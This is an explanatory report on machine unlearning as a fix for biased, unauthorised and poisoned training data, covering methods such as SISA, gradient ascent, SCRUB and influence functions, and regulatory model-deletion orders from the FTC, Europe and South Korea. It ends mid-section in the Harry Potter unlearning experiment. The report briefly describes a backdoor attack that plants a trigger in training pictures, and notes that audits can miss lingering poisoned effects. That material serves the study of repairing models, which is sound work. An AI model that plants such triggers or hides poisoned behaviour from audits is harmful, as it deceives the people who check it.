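# Machine unlearning as a remedy for biased, unauthorised and poisoned training data

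## What machine unlearning is, and the three kinds of bad data it is asked to correct

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the effect of some of its training data, or of what the model learned from that data. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and privacy law drove most of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to make companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers commonly take that right to cover models as well as files, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that the legal question is still open. Developers have since turned to unlearning for other problems with their data, such as bias and deliberate sabotage. What counts as success differs in each case, and a method that works for one can be useless for another.

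### How data gets into the weights

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Large networks have billions of them. The weights start at random values. The training program runs a small batch of examples, perhaps 32, through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch between the outputs and the correct answers. For every weight, it then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this process many thousands of times, with a new batch each time.

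Each training example slightly shifts many of the model's weights, on top of the shifts from every other example, so no example is stored in a place of its own. Deleting a photograph from the dataset after training leaves those weights unchanged. For this reason, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, call deleting raw data alone "relatively meaningless".

Subtracting the shifts caused by the bad photograph is not enough, because training is cumulative. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that every later update depends on the photograph too, since it starts from weights the photograph had already moved. Training is also partly random. Batches come in random order and parallel hardware adds more randomness, so two runs on identical data end at different weights. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and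 colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that logs the update from every batch and later reverses those that involved the unwanted data. This takes a lot of storage, and the result can be a poor approximation of a model that never made those updates.

### Biased, unauthorised and poisoned data

Biased data gives a skewed picture of what the model is supposed to judge. For example, a company might train a hiring model on its own past decisions, which favoured men. A successful repair would make the model rate equally qualified men and women alike, including applicants who resemble nobody in the old files. Kurmanji and colleagues set a blunter goal for bias removal, which is that the model should never reproduce the labels of the examples in the forget set (the training examples that the developer hands over for removal). That goal works where all those labels are wrong, but it would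 be strange for the hiring model, since many of the men the company hired were presumably good candidates.

Unauthorised data may be accurate, but the developer lacks the right to use it. If a patient withdraws consent after a hospital has trained a diagnostic model on their scan, the repaired model should behave as though that scan had never been in the training data. It may well still diagnose the patient correctly if other people's scans provide enough information. Regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered model deletion, the destruction of the whole model.

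Poisoned data consists of examples that someone altered or planted to make the model misbehave. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, built a very simple case by adding a picture of a car labelled "truck" to the training set of a car-or-truck classifier. A backdoor is worse. The attacker might put a small yellow square in the corner of some car pictures and label them all "truck", so that the finished classifier works normally until a picture contains a yellow square. Here the repair has to stop the wrong answer and also restore the right one, which is called healing. A classifier that now labels a car with a yellow square "aeroplane" no longer gives the answer the attacker wanted, but it is still wrong.

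### The retrained model as the standard

All the examples outside the forget set make up the retain set. The obvious benchmark for unlearning is retraining from scratch, which means training a new model on the retain set alone. But since no two training runs end at the same weights, it makes little sense to compare one unlearned model with one retrained model. The usual definition compares probabilities over many runs. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it in a form due to Neel and colleagues. For every set R of possible models,

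Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

R can be any collection of models, such as all those that are more than 90 per cent confident about the withdrawn patient's scan. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small extra difference for rare events. Suppose retraining produces a model in R one time in ten. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the unlearning method must produce a model in R between about 9 and 11 per cent of the time. With ε = 1, the permitted range runs from under 4 per cent to 27 per cent, which is a weak guarantee. Bourtoule and colleagues use the strictest version, in which the two distributions are identical.

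By definition, an unlearned model should behave like one retrained without the forgotten examples, and the retrained model will still get many of them right by generalising from similar ones. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for forget sets chosen at random. For 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on fresh data by five percentage points or more is below 1.4 per cent. A method that drives accuracy on such examples to zero therefore moves the model away from the behaviour it is meant to match. The retrained model is unlikely to reproduce the labels of odd examples, however. If a training picture of a cat is labelled "chair", only a model trained on that picture is likely to answer "chair".

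Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether an example was in the training data. The attacker looks at how the model responds to the example, especially whether it does suspiciously well. Researchers run the same attack on the forget set to test unlearning; it should succeed no more often than it would against a retrained model. Overdoing the removal also fails the test. Kurmanji and colleagues note that an unusually high error on an example can reveal that somebody asked for its removal.

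Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one is a disputed test of unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues report a result by Thudi and colleagues that training on two datasets with no example in common can yield arbitrarily similar weights, so matching the retrained model's weights does not prove that the influence of the data has gone. Goel and colleagues object that changing the training settings changes the retrained model, so a good method may score poorly for failing to match one particular version of it. Even full retraining may not stop a model from producing the removed information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model that never trained on it can still produce from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. Stopping that is suppression, which targets the model's output and may leave its weights unchanged.

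### Untraining and behaviour unlearning

In April 2026 Triantafillou and colleagues argued that researchers had been using "unlearning" for two different problems. The first, untraining, means removing the influence of the listed examples, and its target is the model that retraining on all the other data would give. The second, which they call unlearning proper and this report calls behaviour unlearning, treats the list as a sample of a behaviour. Its target is a model that never trained on any example of that behaviour, listed or not.

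They illustrate this with a dataset of many circles and only a few stars, where the forget set contains two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises circles because plenty of them remain, but it fails on the forgotten star. After behaviour unlearning, it recognises neither shape. The two differ most for examples that the model never memorised individually. Untraining a handful of those barely changes the model, whereas removing the behaviour they represent could require drastic changes.

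Unauthorised data mostly calls for untraining, because the complaint concerns particular records that the developer can usually list. Triantafillou and colleagues classify users' requests to delete their data as untraining, along with the removal of specified copyrighted passages. But an artist who objects to a model imitating a style is asking for behaviour unlearning, even if the request includes a list of paintings.

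Bias nearly always needs behaviour unlearning, since nobody can list every sentence or picture that carries it. Even that definition may not fit bias well, because it assumes an identifiable subset of the training data that a developer could in principle leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities such as edge detection, which arise from many kinds of examples, and a prejudice that runs through half a corpus seems to arise in a similar way.

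For poisoned data, the answer depends on the discovery rate, the share of the bad data that the developer has found. If the developer has found all of it, untraining and behaviour unlearning are equivalent. If not, the rest is still in the retain set, and retraining on that set would poison the model again. Untraining aims to reproduce that retrained model, so even if it succeeds, the result would still be poisoned.

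Membership inference is a fair test of untraining, but it can mislead as a test of behaviour unlearning, because the attack may find no trace of the forget set in a model that still has the behaviour it learned from other examples.

### Retraining, and ways to make it cheaper

To retrain from scratch, the developer deletes the forget set and runs the whole training again. This guarantees that the deleted examples have no influence on the new weights. But it wastes the money spent on the first run, and a full run is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Another deletion request may arrive a week later and require another run.

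Bourtoule and colleagues devised SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) to reduce the computation needed for retraining while keeping the guarantee. The developer splits the data into shards, with each example in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The system chooses each answer by a vote among the models. The developer adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model's weights before each new slice. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the model for the shard containing that example, starting from the last save before the example was added. If the example is in the 41st slice of 50, retraining starts from the weights saved after the first 40.

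With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the much harder ImageNet pictures, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy, counting a right answer anywhere in the top five guesses, fell by more than 19 percentage points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from an already trained network recovered most of the lost accuracy.

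SISA has two drawbacks for correcting bad data. The developer must set it up before training, so it cannot correct a model that was already trained without it. The gain from sharding also disappears once the requests outnumber the shards by about three to one. If 60 poisoned pictures, a modest number for an attack, are scattered at random over 20 shards, on average fewer than one shard contains none of them, so nearly all the shards must be retrained.

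### Editing the weights directly

Other methods, known as approximate unlearning, start from the existing weights and try to get close to the retrained model with much less computation.

The simplest method is to continue training on only the retain set and hope that the influence of the forget set fades. This tends not to work, because the model already does well on the retain set, so the gradients are small, and nothing in the procedure trains the model to forget the forget set. In Kurmanji and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, it was consistently one of the weak methods.

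Gradient ascent computes the same gradient as training does, but on the forget set and with the sign flipped, so that each step increases the loss on those examples. Many versions alternate this with ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer, which is about 0.7 at a probability of one half, 4.6 at one in a hundred and 13.8 at one in a million. Because this loss has no upper limit, it is hard to know when to stop. The analysis in *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that ascent on it makes weights and gradients grow without bound. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a more stable loss for language models, which treats each text to be forgotten as an example of a bad answer.

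Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested ascent on a small image classifier, comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or ruined it. For the most influential training examples, no setting showed any sign of unlearning. On one forget set, some runs successfully removed 0.2 per cent of the data, using about a quarter of the computation needed for full retraining. The researchers attribute the failures to similarities between the forget set and the retain set, which mean that changing the model's behaviour on one also changes its behaviour on the other. They also prove, for a simple classifier, that the procedure can leave the model farther from the retrained one than it was before unlearning.

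The harm is greatest for retained data that resembles the deleted data. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the digits most similar to a 9, in the network's internal representation, lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. In their derivation for linear regression, the extra loss on a retained example grows with the square of its overlap with the deleted one. Replacing the labels of the forget set with random ones, another common method, has much the same effect. Further training on the retain set restores performance on the retained examples, but not necessarily on new inputs that resemble the deleted ones.

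Kurmanji and colleagues designed SCRUB as a more controlled way of pushing. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and adjusts a second copy, the "student". To measure how far apart the two are on an example, it uses the KL divergence between their predicted probabilities, which is zero when the predictions agree. The student's weights then move to minimise

α × (mean distance from teacher on retain set) + γ × (mean ordinary loss on retain set) − (mean distance from teacher on forget set)

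where α and γ are settings that the developer chooses. Trying to do all of this at once made the training swing back and forth, so SCRUB alternates. It makes one pass over the forget set to move the student away from the teacher, then one over the retain set to bring it back, and finishes with a few extra passes over the retain set.

By design, this leaves a high error on the forget set, which is fine for mislabelled data but bad for privacy. For privacy, the developer adds a step called rewinding. The developer saves the student after every pass and sets aside some examples of the same kind as the forget set that were never in training. The final student's error on those examples estimates how a model performs on such data when it has not trained on it. The developer then goes back to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that estimate. In the 2023 comparison, SCRUB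 was the most consistent method across bias, mislabelling and privacy, though only in image classifiers of modest size.

### Influence functions and a worked example

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into machine learning. The idea is to calculate where the weights would end up without an example and skip the retraining. For a model with parameters θ and n training examples, the estimate after deleting one of them is

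new θ ≈ θ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

where g is the gradient of the deleted example's loss and H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss, or how steeply it rises as θ moves away from its best value.

In a simple example, the model is a single number θ fitted to ten data points. Nine of them equal 1 and the bad one equals 11. With the loss ½(θ − x)² for each point x, the best θ is the mean, 20/10 = 2. The gradient for the bad point is θ − x = 2 − 11 = −9, and the curvature is 1. The estimated θ after deleting the bad point is therefore 2 + (2 − 11)/10 = 1.1, while exact retraining on the other nine points gives 1.

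The missing 0.1 comes from the curvature. The formula takes the rate at which θ starts to move as the bad point loses weight, and extrapolates it linearly until the weight is zero. But removing a point also reduces the curvature, which resists movement in θ. The total curvature is 10 with ten points and 9 with nine, so the correct shift is −9/9 = −1, but the formula gives −9/10. A Newton step uses the curvature that remains after the deletion, and gives the correct value, θ = 1. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that the Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss, such as this one. However, it takes much more computation, because each new forget set requires a new inverse of H.

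The error of a tenth grows with the share of data to be removed. With five 1s and five bad 11s, the mean is 6. Removing each 11 shifts the mean by an estimated −0.5, so the estimate after removing all five is 3.5, while the correct answer is 1. The rescaled influence functions of Rubinstein and Hopkins correct each example for its own effect on the curvature. This eliminates the error in the earlier ten-point example, and in their tests on images, text and sound the results were close to those of real retraining. In the five-and-five case the corrected estimate is still 3.2, because the correction ignores how effects add up when examples pull in the same direction, as poisoned examples with a common trigger are likely to do.

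Deep networks bring in errors that the mean of ten numbers cannot show. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated five sources of mismatch with retraining:

- The formula describes a move from the present weights, while retraining begins from random ones and can settle in a quite different place.
- Engineers add a damping term to make H invertible, and this ties the estimate to the present weights.
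- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the gradients have not settled to zero.
- The straight-line approximation ignores changes in curvature, as above.
- Nobody can invert H exactly for a large network, so the inverse is approximate too.

The linear approximation and the approximate inverse mattered least, by a factor of ten or more in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a decent answer to a different question, namely how the present model would shift if it had to stay close to its current predictions. That is good enough for spotting mislabelled examples, but it is a weaker basis for claiming that editing the weights is equivalent to retraining.

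Newer methods trace the effect of each example through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did this with the random choices held fixed. When they removed a random 1 per cent of an image classifier's training data, their predictions of the resulting losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, against 0.25 for earlier methods. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied the method to small language models that were learning arithmetic. Over stretches of 100 training steps, the rank correlation with actual retraining was 0.86 or higher. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation failed because the running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, which compounds to a factor above 10^50. After they capped it, the correlation was only about 0.2. Rankings of individual pieces of data also did not carry over to a second run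 with a different random seed. These methods predict changes in the model's outputs, so they can help a developer decide what to remove, but they do not supply the new weights.

### Concentrated and spread effects

Almost every training step changes almost every weight, so all effects of training data are literally spread across the weights. For unlearning, it matters whether a few weights account for most of a given effect.

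Suppose that some poisoned data adds 5 points to a classifier's score for "truck" on certain inputs. In a concentrated case, the whole effect comes from one weight of size 5, attached to a corner pixel that is blank in ordinary pictures. Setting that weight to zero removes the poison without affecting anything else. In a spread case, training has raised each of 1,000 weights by 0.005, which adds up to the same 5 points on the affected inputs. If the weights are normally about 1 in size, each has changed by only half a per cent, so none stands out. Setting ten of them to zero removes one hundredth of the poison, along with everything useful those ten weights contributed. The proper repair is to subtract 0.005 from each of the 1,000 weights, but to do that the developer would need to know what the weights would have been without the poison.

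Some methods depend on the data's effect being concentrated in particular weights. Selective synaptic dampening, for instance, shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. Gradient ascent and SCRUB can adjust all the weights, so in principle they can remove an effect that is spread across the network. But Dolgova and Stich describe an overlap problem, in which changes aimed at the forgotten examples also affect whatever shares their representation. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly concludes that, in language models, even methods that select parameters carefully cannot fully separate the forget set from the retain set, because both rely on the same regions of the network.

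It is hard to tell in advance which case a developer is facing. A trigger that never occurs in clean data could in principle be stored in a few weights that serve no other purpose, though nothing in training guarantees this. A stereotype is probably much less likely to be stored separately, since the associations behind it come from the same sentences that teach a language model grammar and facts. Retraining from scratch avoids the problem because nobody has to find where the effect is stored.

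## Photos used without consent: orders to delete whole models

When a company has trained a model on data it had no right to use, regulators have mostly ordered it to destroy the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, introduced this remedy in 2019, and several of its best-known cases concern photos of faces. A face-recognition network turns each photo of a face into a list of numbers, called a face embedding, and gives similar lists to photos of the same person. By training on millions of faces, it learns which differences matter for telling people apart, including people who weren't in the training photos. If the company later deletes the photos, it still has a network improved by training on them.

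### OkCupid and Clarifai

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* describes how the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, an image-recognition company. Clarifai's chief executive had emailed one of OkCupid's founders in September 2014 to ask for large sets of users' pictures, and OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid also handed over each user's demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, and no contract limited what it could do with the data. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share data with service providers, business partners and sister companies, or after giving users a chance to opt out. According to the FTC, Clarifai was none of these, and users had no chance to opt out.

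The FTC opened its investigation after the *New York Times* reported on the photos in 2019. OkCupid denied giving users' information to Clarifai. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the agency went to court in May 2022 to make OkCupid's owner, Match, hand over documents. The settlement came on 30 March 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer.

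That settlement did not require Clarifai to delete anything, although the website AI Watch reported that Clarifai had to delete the photos and destroy any face-recognition model trained on them. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), as filed with the court, binds only Match Group Americas and OkCupid's operating company, not Clarifai. It forbids them to misrepresent how they handle personal information and makes them keep records and report to the FTC. It contains no deletion clause and no fine. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, also report that the settlement requires no deletion. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that it lacks the compliance programme found in many earlier privacy orders.

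Clarifai nevertheless said that it had deleted both the photos and the models. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), it certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone else. The public evidence that Clarifai deleted the models is weaker, because it comes from Trahan's office relaying what the company said. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

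The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed copies or derived models survive. Derived models could matter a good deal after so many years, because engineers often start training a new network from an old one's weights or use the old one to label pictures for it. If Clarifai did either, a later model could carry some influence from the OkCupid photos without having trained on them directly.

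### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

The first orders to delete algorithms came out of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data deceptively through an app. In July 2019 the FTC accepted settlements with Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, the app's developer, that required them to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The FTC's *Final Order* against the company, issued that November, covered everything the company had made even partly from the data, expressly including algorithms and equations. The company had ten days from the order's effective date to delete everything, and thirty days to swear that it had done so. But Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the order offers little evidence of how a working business would comply.

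Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to other companies under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The app closed in August 2020, but Paravision stayed in business, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021).

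The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, set separate deadlines for the photos, the embeddings and the models. Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the face embeddings of everyone who had not expressly agreed to them and to destroy all "affected work product". The order defines that term as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users, and biometric information includes ordinary pictures of a face.

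The company could keep the embeddings of users who gave their consent within the 90 days, but it had to delete the models regardless of consent. An embedding comes from one person's picture, so the company can delete it without affecting anyone else's, whereas a model's weights combine the effects of all the pictures. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement to delete the models an "important course correction" from earlier settlements, according to JOLT Digest.

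In 2022 the FTC applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected information from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy any affected work product. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the government had not alleged that the companies trained or used algorithms with the data. The deadline was again 90 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). A federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022.

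In the Rite Aid case of December 2023, the pharmacy chain had used a face recognition system from outside suppliers to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that it wrongly flagged innocent customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos and 60 days to identify and instruct the third parties.

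The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) points out in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that this order may not have covered the model that picked out the wrong people. It covered models built from pictures collected in the shops, so the supplier's faulty software could have survived if it had been trained on other data.

Lee counted at least nine FTC settlements after Cambridge Analytica that required model deletion. The agency has since become less keen on the remedy. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. Hughes and Whitford note that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy also required no deletion of data. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel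 those that unduly burden AI innovation. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the agency then cancelled its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool.

### How the FTC checks, and whether unlearning would comply

Everalbum had to confirm each of the three deletions in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and these statements are the main evidence of compliance. If another law required the company to keep something, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit, the statement had to describe the material and name the law. Within 30 days after that duty ended, the company had to delete the material and swear to the deletion. It also had to submit a sworn compliance report after a year. The FTC could demand further records at ten days' notice, interview willing employees, and send investigators posing as customers.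 The order was to last at least 20 years, and each violation could bring civil penalties.

None of these clauses requires a technical examination of a model. That gap is tolerable for deletion, because an engineer can truthfully swear that certain files are gone without measuring anything, although the FTC has no sure way of finding a copy that somebody forgot or hid. With unlearning, the model file remains, and the company would have to swear that its weights no longer reflect the photos, which it may not be able to verify.

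Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all had to delete models, and none of their orders allowed unlearning instead. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) found similar language in every FTC order for model deletion up to that time. That language seems to rule out unlearning, because a model "developed in whole or in part" with forbidden photos keeps that history however the company later edits its weights. Even if the edited model behaved exactly like one retrained without the photos, it would still be affected work product.

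Retraining from scratch on lawful data would comply, since it produces a new model. SISA training, which divides the data among several models and saves their weights along the way, might comply too. The company would delete all weights computed after the photos were added and resume training from weights saved earlier. A strict regulator could still object if engineers had used the forbidden photos to choose the network's design, because "developed" is a broader word than "trained".

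### Europe and South Korea

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's national privacy regulators, puts more weight on what a model contains now. In its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the Board says that when a model was developed with unlawfully processed personal data, authorities can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that erasure is not possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. When judging proportionality, they may consider what the developer can do to correct the problem, such as retraining the model.

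In the opinion, the Board also considers that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the developer has since made the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data. A model is anonymous if the chance of anyone extracting people's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Authorities would judge this from the developer's documents and from tests against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make the model reproduce its training data.

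This comes closer to accepting a repair than anything in the FTC's orders, but anonymity is a different goal from unlearning. A face-recognition model might reveal nothing about any OkCupid user and still get much of its accuracy from their pictures. Running it would also involve new personal data, the faces of the people it identifies, so European privacy law would still apply to that use.

South Korea has also ordered a model deleted, as the FTC did. In January 2025 its Personal Information Protection Commission told Alipay, the Chinese payment company, to destroy a scoring model. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent. Alipay used the data to calculate for Apple how likely a customer was to have too little money for a payment, though the data also covered Kakao Pay users who had no Apple device. The commission fined Kakao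 Pay about 6 billion won, but the deletion order applied to Alipay, which held the model. In the OkCupid case, by contrast, the FTC acted only against the company that had supplied the data.

### LAION-5B: a corrected dataset and uncorrected models

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the links led to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists supplied by child-protection groups, or about one link in every two and a half million.

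The new list did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one. Thiel had recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the public repository Hugging Face in August 2024, but described this as the planned retirement of old research models. By then many people had downloaded the weights, and other copies stayed in circulation. An order to delete or retrain a model binds its developer but does not remove copies of published weights from other people's computers.

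Untraining could remove the influence of known illegal images, but it would not reliably remove an image generator's ability to make new ones. A generator can produce abuse images by combining what it learned from legal pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. In July 2026 new plaintiffs joined a class action against Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports their claim that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children.

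### The argument for deletion

The usual defence of model deletion is that a wrongdoer should not keep the proceeds. A company that is only fined might still profit if the model earns more than the fine, whereas deletion takes away what the company broke the law to get. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time of the WW settlement, presented that order in these terms in the Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*, saying that the companies had to give up the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay a penalty.

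Unlike editing, deleting the whole model is also certain to remove the data's effect. A regulator can order deletion without knowing where in the weights that effect lies or how large it is.

How strongly a deletion order deters depends on the company and the model. According to a commentary on LexBlog, large companies can probably absorb the loss of a model or two and rebuild within days or weeks, using data they collect through other channels. A start-up whose only product is one model could go out of business. Losing one of the most expensive general-purpose models would hurt even a very rich company, along with everyone who had built products on it.

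### Objections about proportion and fit

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule. A company must delete the whole model if it was trained on even one unlawful record, however little the record contributed and whatever the company knew about it. Applied to LAION-5B, the rule would require destroying every model trained on the full list because of a few thousand links among billions.

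The FTC has called the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement". Wilf-Townsend objects that ordinary disgorgement makes a wrongdoer hand over only the gains its wrong caused, whereas the FTC's wording doesn't require anyone to show that the unlawful data caused any of the model's value. He thinks deletion was at least plausibly proportionate in the cases the agency chose. Everalbum, for example, had taken millions of faces from its own users for the product it was selling. He worries more about private lawsuits, in which a plaintiff with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and force a settlement. Copyright owners have already asked courts to order the destruction of models. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy in a contested case. The judge in the WW case had only approved terms that both sides accepted.

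He would keep deletion but have courts weigh it as they weigh other equitable remedies (orders that a judge shapes to the facts of a case). Courts would ask how culpable the defendant was, compare the harm of deleting the model with the harm of keeping it, and consider whether a narrower remedy would be enough. They might then let a developer keep its model if it had missed a few bad links in a public dataset, but probably not if it had lied to its own customers.

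Lee's main objection is that deletion often harms the wrong party. She distinguishes deletion ordered because of how a company got its data from deletion ordered because of what a model does in use, and argues that supply chains complicate both. One company collects the data, another trains the model, and others build products on it, so destroying the model can hurt innocent customers while barely affecting the company at fault. The OkCupid case fits this description. OkCupid broke its promise to users, but Clarifai had the models, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of anything. An order against OkCupid alone could not have deleted them. The FTC could have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai for deletion, as it had required Rite Aid to do with third parties, but such a request would not bind a company outside the settlement.

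Both objections are stronger when the unlawful data made little difference to the model, which can in principle be measured. Attribution methods that predict how a model would change without certain examples could help a court estimate what the data was worth and order the company to pay that amount. But a company facing a large payment would surely point out that these methods' rankings of individual pieces of data can change from one training run to the next.

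### What proof could replace deletion

Suppose Everalbum had offered the FTC an unlearned model instead. The most direct check would be to retrain without the users' photos and compare the two models. But once the company had retrained, it could use that model. One comparison would also not be enough, because training is partly random. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models for a small image classifier. For a large model, this kind of proof would take far more computing than the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

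Tests that examine only the unlearned model take fewer resources, but they are better at finding failures than at showing success. If membership inference can still pick out the users' photos more often than it should, something has gone wrong. If it cannot, a better attack might, and models have passed audits of this kind while still carrying the effects of poisoned data. Such tests are more useful to a European regulator asking whether outsiders can extract personal data than to the FTC, which wants the company to lose the benefit of the photos.

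A record of the training process would probably be stronger evidence. Thudi and colleagues, who showed how little a model's final weights prove, concluded that a company can only support a claim of unlearning by showing an auditor that it ran a suitable procedure. SISA suits this kind of audit. The company would need to log which photos went into which shard and when, and keep the weights it saved before each slice. It could lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of every saved file with a third party at the time, so that nobody could alter the files later without detection. An auditor could then repeat part of the retraining with the same random choices and check whether the weights matched.

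All this has to be in place before training starts, and companies that take photos without permission are unlikely to have prepared so carefully. The audit would also depend on the company keeping its log honestly, since it would miss any photos left out. And the FTC would have to rewrite its definition of affected work product to let a company keep a model by proving that its current weights do not derive from the forbidden data.

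## Copyrighted text in language models: removing its influence or suppressing its output

Deleting a whole model is especially wasteful when the complaint concerns one author's books, because a large language model learns from trillions of words by other people. Developers would rather make the model forget the books and keep the rest. In the best-known attempt, Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (2023) reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* that they had effectively erased the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, in about one hour of a graphics processor's time. Meta had used more than 184,000 such hours to train it.

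### The Harry Potter experiment

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original Llama gave nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione".

Eldan and Russinovich found that gradient ascent, which penalises the model for predicting the text correctly, worked badly here. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is Harry", penalising the last word mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". Making "Ron" less likely in the sentence about best friends just leads the model to predict "Hermione". They instead trained the model towards the token that a model not trained on the novels would have predicted. They called this the generic prediction and estimated it by combining two methods.

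One method starts by training a copy of the model further on the novels, until it brings up Hogwarts at the slightest excuse. The tokens whose scores rise in this "reinforced" copy are the ones tied to the books, so the formula marks them down:

generic score = original score − α × max(0, reinforced score − original score)

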